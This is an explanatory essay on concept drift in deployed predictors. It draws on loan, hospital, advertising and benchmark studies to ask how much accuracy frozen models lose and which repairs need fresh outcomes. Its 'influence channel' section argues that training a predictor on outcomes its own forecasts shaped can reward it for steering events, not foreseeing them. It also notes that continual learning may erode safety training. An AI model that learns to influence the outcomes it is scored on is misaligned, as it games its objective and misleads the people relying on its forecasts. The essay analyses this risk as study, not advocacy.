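# Concept drift and the pressure to train deployed predictors on fresh outcomes

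## What does it mean to freeze a predictor, and why might updating it be a safety matter?

A predictor is a system that outputs a label, a number or a probability for something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or how a legislator will vote on a bill. Most modern predictors are built with machine learning. Developers collect past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs closely fit those outcomes. Once deployed, the model makes predictions about new cases. If its weights stay fixed from then on, it is a frozen predictor. Its predictions tend to become less accurate as the world changes, and eventually someone proposes retraining it on more recent outcomes.

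Updating a predictor on fresh outcomes is often routine maintenance. It becomes a safety matter when the predictor's own forecasts helped cause some of those outcomes, because training on them can reward the predictor for influencing events as well as for foreseeing them. How serious this risk is depends on how much accuracy a frozen predictor loses, and on whether something safer than training on fresh outcomes can restore it.

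### A loan model, from training to outcome

In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) used a large public record of personal loans from LendingClub, an American online lender, to imitate a lender that trains a model once and never updates it. They fitted three standard types of model to 134,804 loans from 2013 and applied them to 293,057 loans from 2016. For each loan, the model takes inputs, written x, such as the applicant's credit score and debt-to-income ratio, and outputs a probability that the borrower will default. The outcome, y, is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise.

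In real lending, outcomes arrive long after predictions. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) explains that conventional American credit scores predict whether a borrower will be at least 90 days late on a payment within the next eight quarters. A default may show up early, but nobody can mark a borrower as good until the two years are over. When Albanesi and Vamossy built a rival model, their forecasts for the second quarter of 2008 therefore had to come from data for the second quarter of 2006. Even a lender that retrained its model every day would be learning largely from the borrowers of two years ago, and it would have no repayment records for applicants it had turned away.

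Frozen predictors of this kind are in commercial use. According to VantageScore's *Lender FAQs*, VantageScore 4.0 is a static credit-scoring model developed from 45 million credit files covering 2014 to 2016. The Federal Reserve describes an earlier version built the same way, with credit records from June 2003 as the inputs and the state of the accounts in June 2005 as the outcomes. A lender who requests such a score gets one calculated from a current credit file using weights set years earlier.

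### What drifts

This problem is usually called concept drift. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines it as a change between two points in time in the joint distribution P(x,y), or how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. Some writers use the term only for a change in P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs.

Different parts of the joint distribution can change. P(x), the mix of inputs, changes if the lender starts advertising to students and receives more applications with short credit histories. P(y), the overall rate of the outcome, changed in the LendingClub data, where the default rate rose from 15.6% for 2013 loans to 23.3% for 2016 loans. P(y|x) changes if people with the same income, debts and credit score default more often than they used to, perhaps because jobs have become less secure. Researchers often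 call a change in P(y|x) "real" drift and a change in P(x) alone "virtual" drift.

*From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) points out that none of these parts can change without at least one other distribution changing too. The default rate is the average of P(y|x) over the applicants, so if it rises, either riskier people are applying or the same sort of people have become riskier. Shoeibi and colleagues could not tell which had happened at LendingClub. They could not even be sure that lending had become riskier, because the public release leaves out loans that were still unresolved when the data were gathered, which may have skewed the later years.

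Drift also varies in timing. Gama and colleagues illustrate sudden drift with a chemical plant that replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns alternate for a while, with the new one becoming more common. In incremental drift, the pattern changes in many small steps, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In recurring drift, an old pattern returns. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) gives the example of public transport use, which switches between weekday and weekend patterns. A single unusual month does not count as drift. A frozen model stays wrong after a sudden and lasting change, but under recurring drift it may become accurate again without updating. A developer who retrained it in the meantime would have discarded something useful.

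A change in P(x) is visible in the inputs as they arrive, but detecting a change in P(y|x) typically requires known outcomes, as Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues note in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026). A developer who wants to know whether a model still works therefore has a reason to collect fresh outcomes before any retraining begins.

A change in P(x,y), the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, is not enough to identify its cause. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Severely ill patients are more likely to receive a certain treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery can change too, even though the treatment works as well as before. Similarly, when defaults rise among borrowers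 with a given credit score, the cause could be a weaker economy or the lender's own pricing. A predictor can also go wrong because it lacks current facts, even if the link between the full evidence and the outcome has not changed, and that problem may have a different remedy.

### Putting a number on lost accuracy

The common measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If a model gives a borrower a 20% chance of default and the borrower defaults, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If the borrower repays, the score is 0.04. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

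The three LendingClub models scored between 0.127 and 0.130 on 2013 loans held back from training, and between 0.175 and 0.180 on the 2016 loans. A rise of nearly 0.05 looks like a heavy price for three years of neglect. Most of it has nothing to do with neglect. Suppose a share p of borrowers default and a forecaster gives every one of them the same probability f. The average Brier score is then

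p(1 − p) + (p − f)².

The first term measures how unpredictable the outcomes are for someone who knows only the overall rate, and it grows as p approaches one half. It rose by 0.047 between 2013 and 2016, from 0.132 to 0.179, even for a forecaster who knew each year's default rate exactly. Only the second term measures the error from using an outdated rate. It is about 0.006 for a forecaster who still predicts 15.6% in a year when 23.3% defaulted.

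Shoeibi and colleagues found a similar result when they trained new models on 2016 loans and tested them against the old ones on the same held-out 2016 cases. The new models were better by 0.0076 on average. The old models also ranked borrowers by risk no worse in 2016 than in 2013. In both years, the chance that a model would rate a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer was between 0.61 and 0.66, which is mediocre.

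The drift can still do harm. A lender that had set its prices for about 16 defaults in 100 loans would have seen 23. Raising every forecast by the same constant, on a suitable scale, removed 64% to 93% of the mismatch between predicted and actual default rates. But Shoeibi and colleagues needed the 2016 outcomes to choose that constant, and a lender deciding on those loans in 2016 would not have had them.

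### Degrees of freezing

There are several arrangements between a model that is never updated and one that learns continuously. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort AI systems by what carries over from one use to the next, on a scale from CL0 to CL3 ("CL" stands for continual learning).

| Regime | What can change after deployment | Level | In the loan example |
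|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, independent queries | Only the inputs of each query | CL0 | An old formula scores today's credit file |
| Fixed weights, new context | The text in front of the model, until the session ends | CL1 | A language model reads this month's unemployment figures before it assesses an application |
| Fixed weights, lasting external store | Notes or documents that the system can look up in later sessions | CL2 | The system keeps a searchable file of past loans and how they ended |
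| Periodic retraining | The weights, whenever the developer releases a new version | None | Every January the lender fits a new model to recent loans |
| Online training | The weights, continually or at very short intervals | CL3 | Each default or repayment adjusts the weights soon after it arrives |

Pacchiardi and colleagues use "frozen" for CL0 alone. The broader definition, which depends only on whether the weights change, also covers predictors at CL1 and CL2. This broader version of freezing is the one worth defending, since hardly anybody proposes to forecast next year's events with a model cut off from all news. Periodic retraining has no level on the scale because the scale covers systems that adapt by themselves, whereas developers release new versions deliberately. For the present problem, periodic retraining still belongs on the scale because it puts recent outcomes into the weights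 as online training does, only later and in larger batches.

Gama and colleagues describe online training as a loop of predicting, diagnosing and updating. The model makes a forecast, the true outcome arrives, and the next version of the model trains on that example. The outcome can arrive within minutes for road traffic but can take two years for loans, so even prompt updates to a loan model would rely on old information.

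Recalibration, which adjusts a model's output probabilities without changing the underlying model, is a step between freezing a model and retraining it. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared the three approaches on LendingClub loans issued from 2010 to 2018. A model trained on earlier loans and never updated had a mean Brier score of 0.1468. Yearly recalibration improved this to 0.1449, and yearly retraining on the previous three years of loans improved it to 0.1400. This order is expected, but the size of the gap probably overstates the benefit of retraining. The model for 2015 was trained on loans issued between 2012 and 2014, and a real lender in January 2015 could not have known how most of the 2014 loans would end. The frozen model was also trained only on loans from the platform's first two and a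 half years, which fell during a financial crisis.

The upper rungs pose a safety risk whether or not the predictor influences anything. Developers test a system before release and use the results to judge how it will behave in use. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that this stops working once a system goes on learning, because the system in use is no longer the one that was tested. They list ways it could go wrong, including a gradual loss of the model's safety training. Their evidence for systems that change their own weights is mostly by analogy with one-off retraining, which has produced such side effects. Periodic retraining is less of a problem here because the developer can test every version before releasing it.

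### The influence channel

An influence channel is the path by which a prediction changes the outcome that later scores or trains the predictor. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This influence is strong in consumer credit, where, according to Albanesi and Vamossy, the size and price of a loan depend mostly on the borrower's score. Influence can also make a forecast fail. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a hospital model that flags patients likely to be readmitted, so that staff step in and prevent the readmission. In both cases, the records show the effect as an ordinary outcome. If a bank switched to a model that led it to offer more cheap loans, some people who had looked risky would manage to repay.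 This would look like real drift because, as *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) notes, it would appear in the data as a shift in the relationship between borrowers' features and repayment.

The argument for concern has three steps. Drift makes a frozen predictor less accurate, the lost accuracy creates demand for training on fresh outcomes, and the predictor may have influenced those outcomes, in which case training can reward that influence. Any of these steps could turn out to be weak. The LendingClub models lost fairly little accuracy over three years without being updated. New context or an external store might recover much of what a frozen model loses, without training on outcomes. And there are many outcomes a predictor can't influence, either because nobody acted on the forecast or because acting on it makes no difference, as with tomorrow's rain.

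Perdomo and colleagues observe that developers habitually respond to shifts in their data by retraining, whatever the cause. A bank whose own interest rates had pushed up defaults would see the default figures climb, conclude that its model was out of date, and train the next one on the new figures.

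## What goes out of date, the facts or the link between evidence and outcome?

The bank in that example knows only that its forecasts have got worse. The reason may be stale knowledge, meaning missing or outdated facts about the present. For example, the credit file lacks last month's missed payment, or a language model still names the previous finance minister as the current one. Supplying the fact repairs the forecast. The reason could also be outcome-mapping drift, a change in how likely an outcome is given the same full evidence, so that a forecaster with every relevant fact still gives the wrong probability.

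A fact can reach a frozen predictor through its inputs, whereas a changed probability usually shows up only in outcomes.

### The price of an old pass rate

Imagine a legislature in which a committee must approve each bill before the full chamber votes. In the past, 60% of the bills that cleared committee went on to pass. Now 35% do. A forecaster trained in the earlier period learns that a bill has cleared committee, has every other relevant fact about it, and still gives it a 0.60 chance. Its expected Brier score is

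0.35 × 0.65 + (0.35 − 0.60)² = 0.2275 + 0.0625 = 0.29.

Only the second term, 0.0625, is the price of the old mapping.

Suppose one bill in five clears committee and the rest fail. Under the old pass rate, a forecaster without news of the committee's vote gives every bill a 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 chance of passing. That is far too low for a bill that has already cleared committee, but one sentence of news would correct it without new outcomes or retraining.

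| Forecaster, judging a bill that has cleared committee | Expected Brier score if 60% still pass | Expected Brier score if 35% now pass |
|---|---|---|
| Has not heard of the vote, says 0.12 | 0.470 | 0.280 |
| Has heard of the vote, says 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.290 |
| Has heard of the vote and uses the current pass rate | 0.240 | 0.2275 |

When only 35% pass, the uninformed forecaster does slightly better than the informed one. The missing news of the vote pushes its forecast down, the outdated pass rate pushes it up, and the errors partly cancel. Giving it the news would worsen its score, and a developer might wrongly conclude that current information is useless.

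### Supplying the full evidence

We can tell the faults apart by giving the forecaster all the relevant evidence, as it stood when the forecast was due, and checking whether the error persists. If the error disappears, the forecaster lacked facts, but if it persists, the link between evidence and outcome has probably changed. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, a survey by Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), gives a formal version of this idea, in which there is no "real" drift if the outcome is statistically independent of the date once the inputs are known. Knowing which year a bill came from would then not help someone who had the full evidence on it to predict its outcome. Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions drawn from the news, includes an extreme version of the test, in which a language model reads the article that contains the answer.

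The test uses outcomes only to measure the error, and it may not need many. If only 9 of the next 25 bills to clear committee passed, a developer would have good reason to be suspicious, because the chance of so few passing under the old 60% rate is about 1.3%.

For models with a fixed set of inputs, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write the change in average loss between an old period (0) and a new one (1) as

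E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀].

Here ℓ is the loss, such as the Brier score, and Z₀(x) and Z₁(x) are the average losses on cases with inputs x in each period. The bracketed term is the loss from a changed mix of cases. The last term is the loss from different outcomes for the same inputs. In the committee example the mix has not changed, so the last term accounts for the whole increase, from 0.24 to 0.29.

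That increase of 0.05 is smaller than the 0.0625 that the forecaster loses by using its old mapping, because the votes have also become slightly easier to predict. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, avoided this problem by training a new model on the later period and comparing both models on the same later cases. Comparing each old model with its own past performance flagged 72 prediction tasks as having drifted, but in 35 of them a new model did not do meaningfully better. That comparison also missed 61 tasks in which a new model did help, such as predicting who would have a colonoscopy in 2020. The 2019 model ranked patients better in 2020 than it had in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data ranked them better still.

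### When a missing variable looks like a changed world

The test can mislead when the evidence omits something that affects the outcome. Suppose a bill's chances after committee depend on whether the majority leader backs it. Backed bills pass 75% of the time and the others 15%, and neither rate has changed. If the leader used to back three quarters of the bills that cleared committee and now backs one third, the overall pass rate falls from 60% to 35%, as in the earlier example. A developer with no record of the leader's position would conclude that the link between evidence and outcome had changed, although the link between the full evidence and the outcome is the same.

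The general formula, for a hidden variable u, is

P(y|x) = Σᵤ P(y|x,u) P(u|x).

P(y|x) can change because the hidden variable u has become more or less common, even if every P(y|x,u) stays the same. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly a hidden variable can mislead a model. In its simulation, the outcome rises with the input within every group of cases, but the groups differ in the hidden variable, and a line fitted to all the cases together slopes downwards. Adding summary statistics for each group restored the right direction. Adding a proxy, an observed variable that carries information about the hidden one, improved the predictions further, and a model given the hidden variable itself did best.

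Diagnosis by elimination has the same weakness. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes such a procedure for credit models that have become worse at separating defaulters from repayers. The validator first tests whether a change in the portfolio's composition explains the decline, then whether a shift in the inputs does, and attributes the remainder to concept drift. This remainder will include the effects of anything nobody recorded.

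Taken to its limit, this reasoning rules out outcome-mapping drift altogether. There is always some reason why the pass rate fell, and if that reason counts as evidence, the same full evidence never recurs with a different probability. The distinction is useful only if "full evidence" means what somebody could realistically have recorded and supplied at the time of the forecast.

Some cases are borderline. Ji and colleagues found that the share of patients with congestive heart failure who received an inpatient consultation within three months fell from 7.5% to 1.8% in 2019. They attribute the fall to Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, which had stopped paying for such consultations. A regression model trained on diagnoses and prescriptions has no input for a payment rule. A language model could read about the rule and lower its forecast, but it could not work out the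 1.8% figure from the announcement alone.

A capable model can also learn a new mapping from recent cases in its context. Suppose a forecaster gives its old pass rate as much weight as 20 observed bills. After reading that 9 of the latest 25 passed, it would forecast (12 + 9)/(20 + 25), or about 0.47. The error from its old mapping would drop from 0.0625 to about 0.014 with no change to its weights. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) applies in-context learning to tabular data that shifts over time. A developer who includes recent results in the "full evidence" may see the error disappear and wrongly conclude that only a fact was missing. For a clean test, the evidence should leave out recent outcomes of the same kind.

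### What the large comparisons found

The best-known evidence that changes in the link between inputs and outcome account for most lost accuracy comes from WhyShift, a benchmark that Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* in 2023. They trained models on tables of American census data and traffic records from one setting, tested them in another, and divided the lost accuracy between changes in the inputs, P(x), and changes in the link, P(y|x). In 87.2% of the 169 pairs of settings where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, the change in P(y|x) accounted for over half of the loss. (The paper's introduction gives 80%.) For example, a model trained in California to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 was 10.3 points less accurate in Puerto Rico, and the change in P(y|x) accounted for 89% of that drop.

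Later work supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025), an expanded version of the study, covers 172 pairs from eight datasets. Changes in P(y|x) were again the most common kind, and methods designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) extends the comparison to 7,650 pairs and warns that the original data may reveal little about the new setting.

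But these results are much weaker evidence about frozen predictors than the percentages suggest. Almost all of WhyShift's pairs compare different places, including all 7,650 of the later ones. A model moved from California to Puerto Rico faces a different economy immediately, while a frozen model usually stays in the same place and gets older. Liu and colleagues give detailed results for one comparison across time, a model of public health coverage trained on 2010 data and tested on 2017 data. It lost 6.4 points, and the change in P(y|x) accounted for only 13% of that loss. This differs from the overall pattern, and although one comparison can't establish a rule, it is the one closest to the problem of freezing.

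Liu and colleagues also suspect that missing variables caused much of the change in P(y|x) that they measured in WhyShift. Census tables leave out many of the local economic and political conditions that affect income. If that suspicion is right, much of the measured change would disappear with fuller records. They expect the problem to be milder for images and text, where the input often contains most of the information needed to predict the outcome.

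Ji and colleagues tested how well predictions of 242 health outcomes held up from year to year between 2015 and 2020, using insurance claims for more than 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. This gave them 1,010 tasks. A model trained on the current year beat the previous year's model across the whole population in only 98 of them, or 9.7%, and 62 of those 98 were in the pandemic year of 2020. In 93% of tasks, however, a search found some group of patients for whom the older model was worse. The search could use the outcomes themselves to define the group, so the 93% figure is better evidence that averages hide problems in some groups than that almost every model fails.

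Some of the 98 cases had little to do with patients' health. Laboratories switched to a new formula for estimating kidney function and filed the results under a different code, so correct predictions of a low result did not count as correct. With the six relevant codes merged into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models performed equally well on 2018 patients.

Others look like real changes in the link between evidence and outcome, and they vary greatly in size. Among patients recently discharged from a nursing facility, the share who received nursing care in the next three months rose from 16% to 55% in 2016. A forecaster still using 16% would add (0.55 − 0.16)², or about 0.15, to its average Brier score for this group. For the consultations that Medicare stopped covering, the same calculation gives only 0.003.

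### Calibration drift in hospitals

Medicine has the longest record of tracking how fixed models perform over time. Studies typically find that a model still ranks patients correctly but its probabilities become wrong, which researchers call calibration drift. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, an older thesis on American veterans' hospitals, compared seven kinds of model for predicting kidney injury and death after admission. All seven kept their ability to rank patients but lost calibration, though random forests and neural networks lost less than regressions.

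In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) examined whether 48 patient characteristics, such as cardiac arrest or high blood pressure, kept the same association with death over time. They used data from 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units in southern Poland between 2010 and 2020. The association changed for 22 characteristics, but only six of those changes remained after adjustment for the other recorded characteristics and for which hospitals were contributing data. Patients with cancer, for example, appeared to do much better over time, but a regional cancer unit had also begun to supply more of the cases.

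The practical damage was small. Liberski and colleagues repeatedly fitted a model to earlier admissions and tested it on the next batch. The model ranked patients as well in the new period as in the old, and the relative weights of the characteristics still held, but the overall level of risk had changed. For the last batch, the model predicted that 44.4% would die, and 40.5% did. Spread evenly over the patients, that error would add only about 0.0015 to the Brier score. Liberski and colleagues call this level drift, and a developer can correct it by re-estimating one number. Even this may not be a real change in the mapping, because the registry has no consistent measure of how ill patients were on arrival.

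In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models. The calibration slope, a common check on such systems, is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. For a system that predicts transfer to intensive care, the slope fell from 1.01 before deployment to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 after that. At a slope of 0.71, if the model puts one patient's odds at ten times another's, the real ratio is about five. The system's ranking of patients worsened more slowly. The chance that it rated a random patient who needed transfer above one who did not fell from 0.82 to 0.81 and then to 0.78.

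The decline followed missing and late inputs much more closely than changes in the patient population, which had little to do with it. These inputs included recent vital signs and laboratory results that had not arrived when the model ran. Like the forecaster without news of the committee's vote, these systems lacked current information, and the natural repair would be to fix the supply of data. Kopanitsa measured associations at a single organisation, so something else may have caused both the missing data and the lost calibration. Still, a developer who saw only the falling slope could easily have concluded that the world had changed and retrained the model.

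A low slope need not mean that anything changed. In *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, a model built on 928 patients had a slope of 0.58 when researchers applied it to 152 later ones, although neither the inputs nor the rate of thirst differed significantly. Models fitted to small samples often have low slopes from the start because their probabilities are too extreme. This is less likely to explain the low slopes of Kopanitsa's four systems, which all had slopes close to 1 before deployment.

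### Which repairs need new outcomes

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) matches remedies to causes. If the mix of cases has changed, a developer can reweight the existing training data to match the current mix, which requires new inputs but no new outcomes. If an important variable is missing, the developer can collect it. If neither remedy works, the developer can gather new cases and their outcomes from the changed setting.

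Adding a missing variable does require outcome data, but old outcomes may be enough. In the legislature, a researcher could look up whether the leader had backed each bill in the original training data and learn the 75% and 15% pass rates from those votes. The votes took place before the forecaster was deployed, so its predictions cannot have influenced them. The forecaster would then need only the leader's current position on each new bill. Stale knowledge may need only retrieval, which fetches current documents and places them in the model's input.

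A real change in the mapping leaves fewer options. A developer can restrict the model to inputs whose link with the outcome has stayed stable, but Ji and colleagues point out that this may throw away useful information. They also describe a correction that multiplies each old probability by

Pₜ(y|c) / Pₜ₋₁(y|c),

where c is a small set of inputs that captures the change. Estimating this ratio takes fewer recent outcomes than fitting a whole new model, but it takes some, and Ji and colleagues doubt that a suitable set of inputs exists in most healthcare settings.

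Of these faults, therefore, only outcome-mapping drift creates a real need for recent outcomes, and that need may be modest. Liu and colleagues found that a small amount of data from the new setting helps a lot. The developer could put twenty-five recent votes into the forecaster's context or use them to make a single correction to its probabilities, and neither would require training that rewards the forecaster for matching them.

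## How much accuracy do frozen conventional models lose?

The more accuracy a frozen predictor loses in practice, the more a developer needs even those twenty-five votes. Most measurements are of conventional models, which learn a single task, such as predicting flight delays or ad clicks. Their losses range from nothing to a halving of the correlation between predictions and outcomes.

### The ageing test

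Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, reported that 91% of the cases they tested got worse with age. They used 32 datasets from four industries:

- 15 sets of flight delays, one for each of 15 American airports
- 11 sets of share prices, where the task was to predict the next day's close
- 4 sets of patient delays at outpatient facilities
- 2 sets of weather records from Basel, for the next day's temperature and humidity

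The researchers applied four standard types of model to each dataset, giving 128 pairs of model and dataset: ridge regression (a linear model), random forests, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. They kept only data without abrupt changes in the outcome, and only pairs that predicted well at the start, with the model explaining between 70% and 90% of the variance in the outcome (R²).

The test imitates deployment. A simulation picks a random date t₀, trains the model on the year before it, and then applies the model to data from dT days later. The result is a ratio of mean squared errors (MSE),

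E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

which equals 1 if the model is as accurate as on the day it was trained and 2 if its error has doubled. With 20,000 simulations at random dates and ages, Vela and colleagues could plot how the ratio changes as a model gets older.

The 91% is the proportion of pairs that degraded, about 116 of the 128, and does not measure how much accuracy they lost. The paper gives no threshold for degradation, so a pair whose error rose by 2% may count the same as one whose error grew tenfold. Elsewhere Vela and colleagues treat a model as accurate until its error doubles, but they do not say that they used this threshold for the count. Even a doubling can be mild or severe, depending on how accurate the model was to begin with. If the variance of the outcome stays the same, a doubling lowers an R² of 0.9 to 0.8, but an R² of 0.7 to 0.4. The 128 pairs are also far from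 independent, because 26 of the 32 datasets cover airports or shares. Shares tend to rise and fall together, and one storm can delay flights at many airports.

The shapes of the error curves are more informative than the count. In gradual degradation, the error grows no faster than a straight line and sometimes falls back. In explosive degradation, a model works well for a long time, in one case about a year, and then fails abruptly. In other pairs, the typical error stays low while the gap between good and bad deployments widens, so a developer who watches only the average misses the change. Some errors rise and fall over a 365-day cycle. A neural network trained on three months of weather had larger seasonal swings in error than one trained on a full year, and the season affected its accuracy more than its age did.

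The errors of one hospital model and one weather model stayed almost flat for several years. On one dataset, a ridge regression remained accurate while a neural network trained on the same data failed. The choice of model may also explain part of the 91%. Random forests and boosted trees have trouble predicting values outside the range they saw in training, so they will mispredict a share price that climbs steadily, even if its daily movements follow the same pattern as before. A developer could avoid much of that loss by predicting the daily change in price instead.

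A frozen model is a fixed function f, and its expected error is the average of (y − f(x))² over the joint distribution P(x,y). If that distribution is the same on two dates, so is the expected error. A systematic rise in error with age therefore means that the distribution has changed, perhaps only with the season. Vela and colleagues go too far when they conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift because it appears in data that look stable. Their results do support the weaker and more useful point that a developer can't rule out harmful drift by looking at a chart of the outcome.

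### What a day of freshness is worth in advertising

Advertising companies have the best evidence on how much accuracy frozen models lose. They learn within minutes whether a user clicked, they make a huge number of predictions, and they can compare versions of the same model that were last trained at different times.

They often measure accuracy by normalised entropy, which is the model's average log loss divided by that of a forecaster who always states the overall click rate. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Lower normalised entropy is better, and a value of 1 means that the model predicts no better than that forecaster.

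*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports the classic experiment. Facebook's engineers trained models on one day of data and tested them on each of the following six days. Accuracy fell as the gap grew, and they estimated that training daily instead of weekly would cut normalised entropy by about 1%. The choice of model mattered more, since combining decision trees with logistic regression beat either method alone by more than 3%.

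A recent experiment separates the effect of old weights from that of old inputs. In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) describe a click model for a real-time advertising auction that handles about a hundred thousand requests a second. They froze the model's weights for up to four days but kept supplying each user's latest history. Its advantage over the production system still shrank by about 0.05 percentage points of normalised entropy a day. That advantage was 0.81% in the main offline comparison, so at this rate it would disappear in about 16 days, although the experiment did not test gaps longer than four days.

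Even these small losses matter commercially. In a live test, the same model gave advertisers 4.65% more value in sales and other conversions for their budgets. If value moves in proportion to normalised entropy, which is a crude assumption, each day of age reduces that value by about 0.3%. Ploshkin and colleagues now fine-tune the model every day on the last three days of outcomes. Because preparing the data and deploying the result take time, the weights in use are still one to two days behind.

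In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) tested a much older model at Yandex, the Russian search company. A large network compresses each user's history into a stored summary, which then helps to predict clicks. They measured how much the system reduced log loss per click compared with the existing production ranker. The reduction was 3.40 points smaller when the large network was six months old. In other tests on the same kind of search advertising, comparable versions of the system achieved reductions of 11.7 to 15 points, so freezing the network for six months probably removed about a quarter of the system's benefit.

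With an up-to-date network but user summaries that were five days old, the loss was only 0.38 points. Ovchinnikov and colleagues conclude that retraining is much more important than refreshing the summaries, but they are comparing a six-month-old network with five-day-old summaries. On average, the loss grew by about 0.076 points for each day the summaries aged and about 0.019 for each day the network aged, a fourfold difference. Their conclusion makes sense for Yandex, where the summaries are never very old, but it doesn't show that fresh summaries matter little.

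### From days to minutes

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trains some recommendation models continually. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe the system and test how often it needs to pass newly trained weights to the servers that make predictions. In a simulation on a week of public advertising data from the company Criteo, they trained a model on the first five days, then went through the last two in order. One version stayed frozen, while the others kept learning from each batch of clicks after predicting them.

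Their measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random clicked advertisement above a random unclicked one.

| Weights in use | Average AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| Frozen after the first five days | 79.42 to 79.44 |
| Updated about every 5 hours | 79.66 |
| Updated about every hour | 79.78 |
| Updated about every 30 minutes | 79.80 |

Models frozen for up to two days lost between 0.24 and 0.37 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from updating at all, and going from hourly to half-hourly updates added only 0.02 points.

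In ByteDance's live test on one of its advertising models, online training improved AUC by between 14.0% and 18.1% on each of seven days. The largest gain in the simulation, expressed in the same way, was under 0.5%. An improvement of 14% would raise an AUC of 79.4% to above 90%, and fresher weights alone seem unlikely to produce so large a gain. The paper does not give the age of the model trained in batches, so the result can't be converted into a loss of accuracy per day or per month. The two models may also have faced different cases, because in a live test each model influences which advertisements users see and can click. Although the simulation is smaller and more artificial, it is the better guide to how much freshness itself improved accuracy.

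ByteDance updates different parts of the model at different rates. Most of the weights form a table with a row of numbers for each user, video or advertisement, and every few minutes the system refreshes the rows that have changed. The rest is a neural network that turns those rows into predictions, which ByteDance updates only once a day. Liu, Zou and colleagues saw no obvious loss from this delay. This suggests that facts about particular people and items go stale faster than the general relationship between evidence and outcome. But most recommendation systems learn those facts from clicks and store them in the weights, so an engineer who wanted to freeze the weights would need another way to supply them, such as the user histories in X-split Argus.

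Later work at this timescale has found gains of similar size. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, note that sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte table between data centres takes more than 26 minutes, during which predictions come from old weights. They instead trained small corrections on the servers that make the predictions, which improved accuracy by between 0.04% and 0.24% over methods that send only the changed weights. They cite industry estimates that a 0.1% drop in accuracy can cost millions in revenue.

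### Benchmarks that test models on the future

Outside advertising, researchers usually measure this loss by training a model on old records and testing it on later ones. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) contains six such tasks. The table shows how a model with ordinary training scored on held-out cases from its training period and on later cases. The last column comes from a control experiment in which the model also trained on data from the later period.

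| Task | Own period (%) | Later period, old training data (%) | Later period, data from all periods (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from school yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| News category from a headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
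| Subject of a research paper from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

Scores fall by an average of 11.5 percentage points from the first column to the second, or 15% of the starting level. (The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%.) Some of this fall may occur because the later cases are harder, a weakness of such comparisons that Ji and colleagues exposed in health insurance data. The last two columns avoid this problem by testing both models on the same later period. For five of the six tasks, training on newer data recovers most of the lost accuracy. The yearbook figures are a little less certain, since the control experiment gives 82.0% for the old model instead of 79.5%.

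Readmission is the exception. The old model's accuracy fell by almost 12 points, from 73% to 61%, but the model trained on newer data did even worse. Yao and colleagues write that the control shows large gaps on every task, but on this task the gap is in the old model's favor. A hospital that saw such a drop would have good reason to retrain its model, but on this evidence retraining in that way would not have helped.

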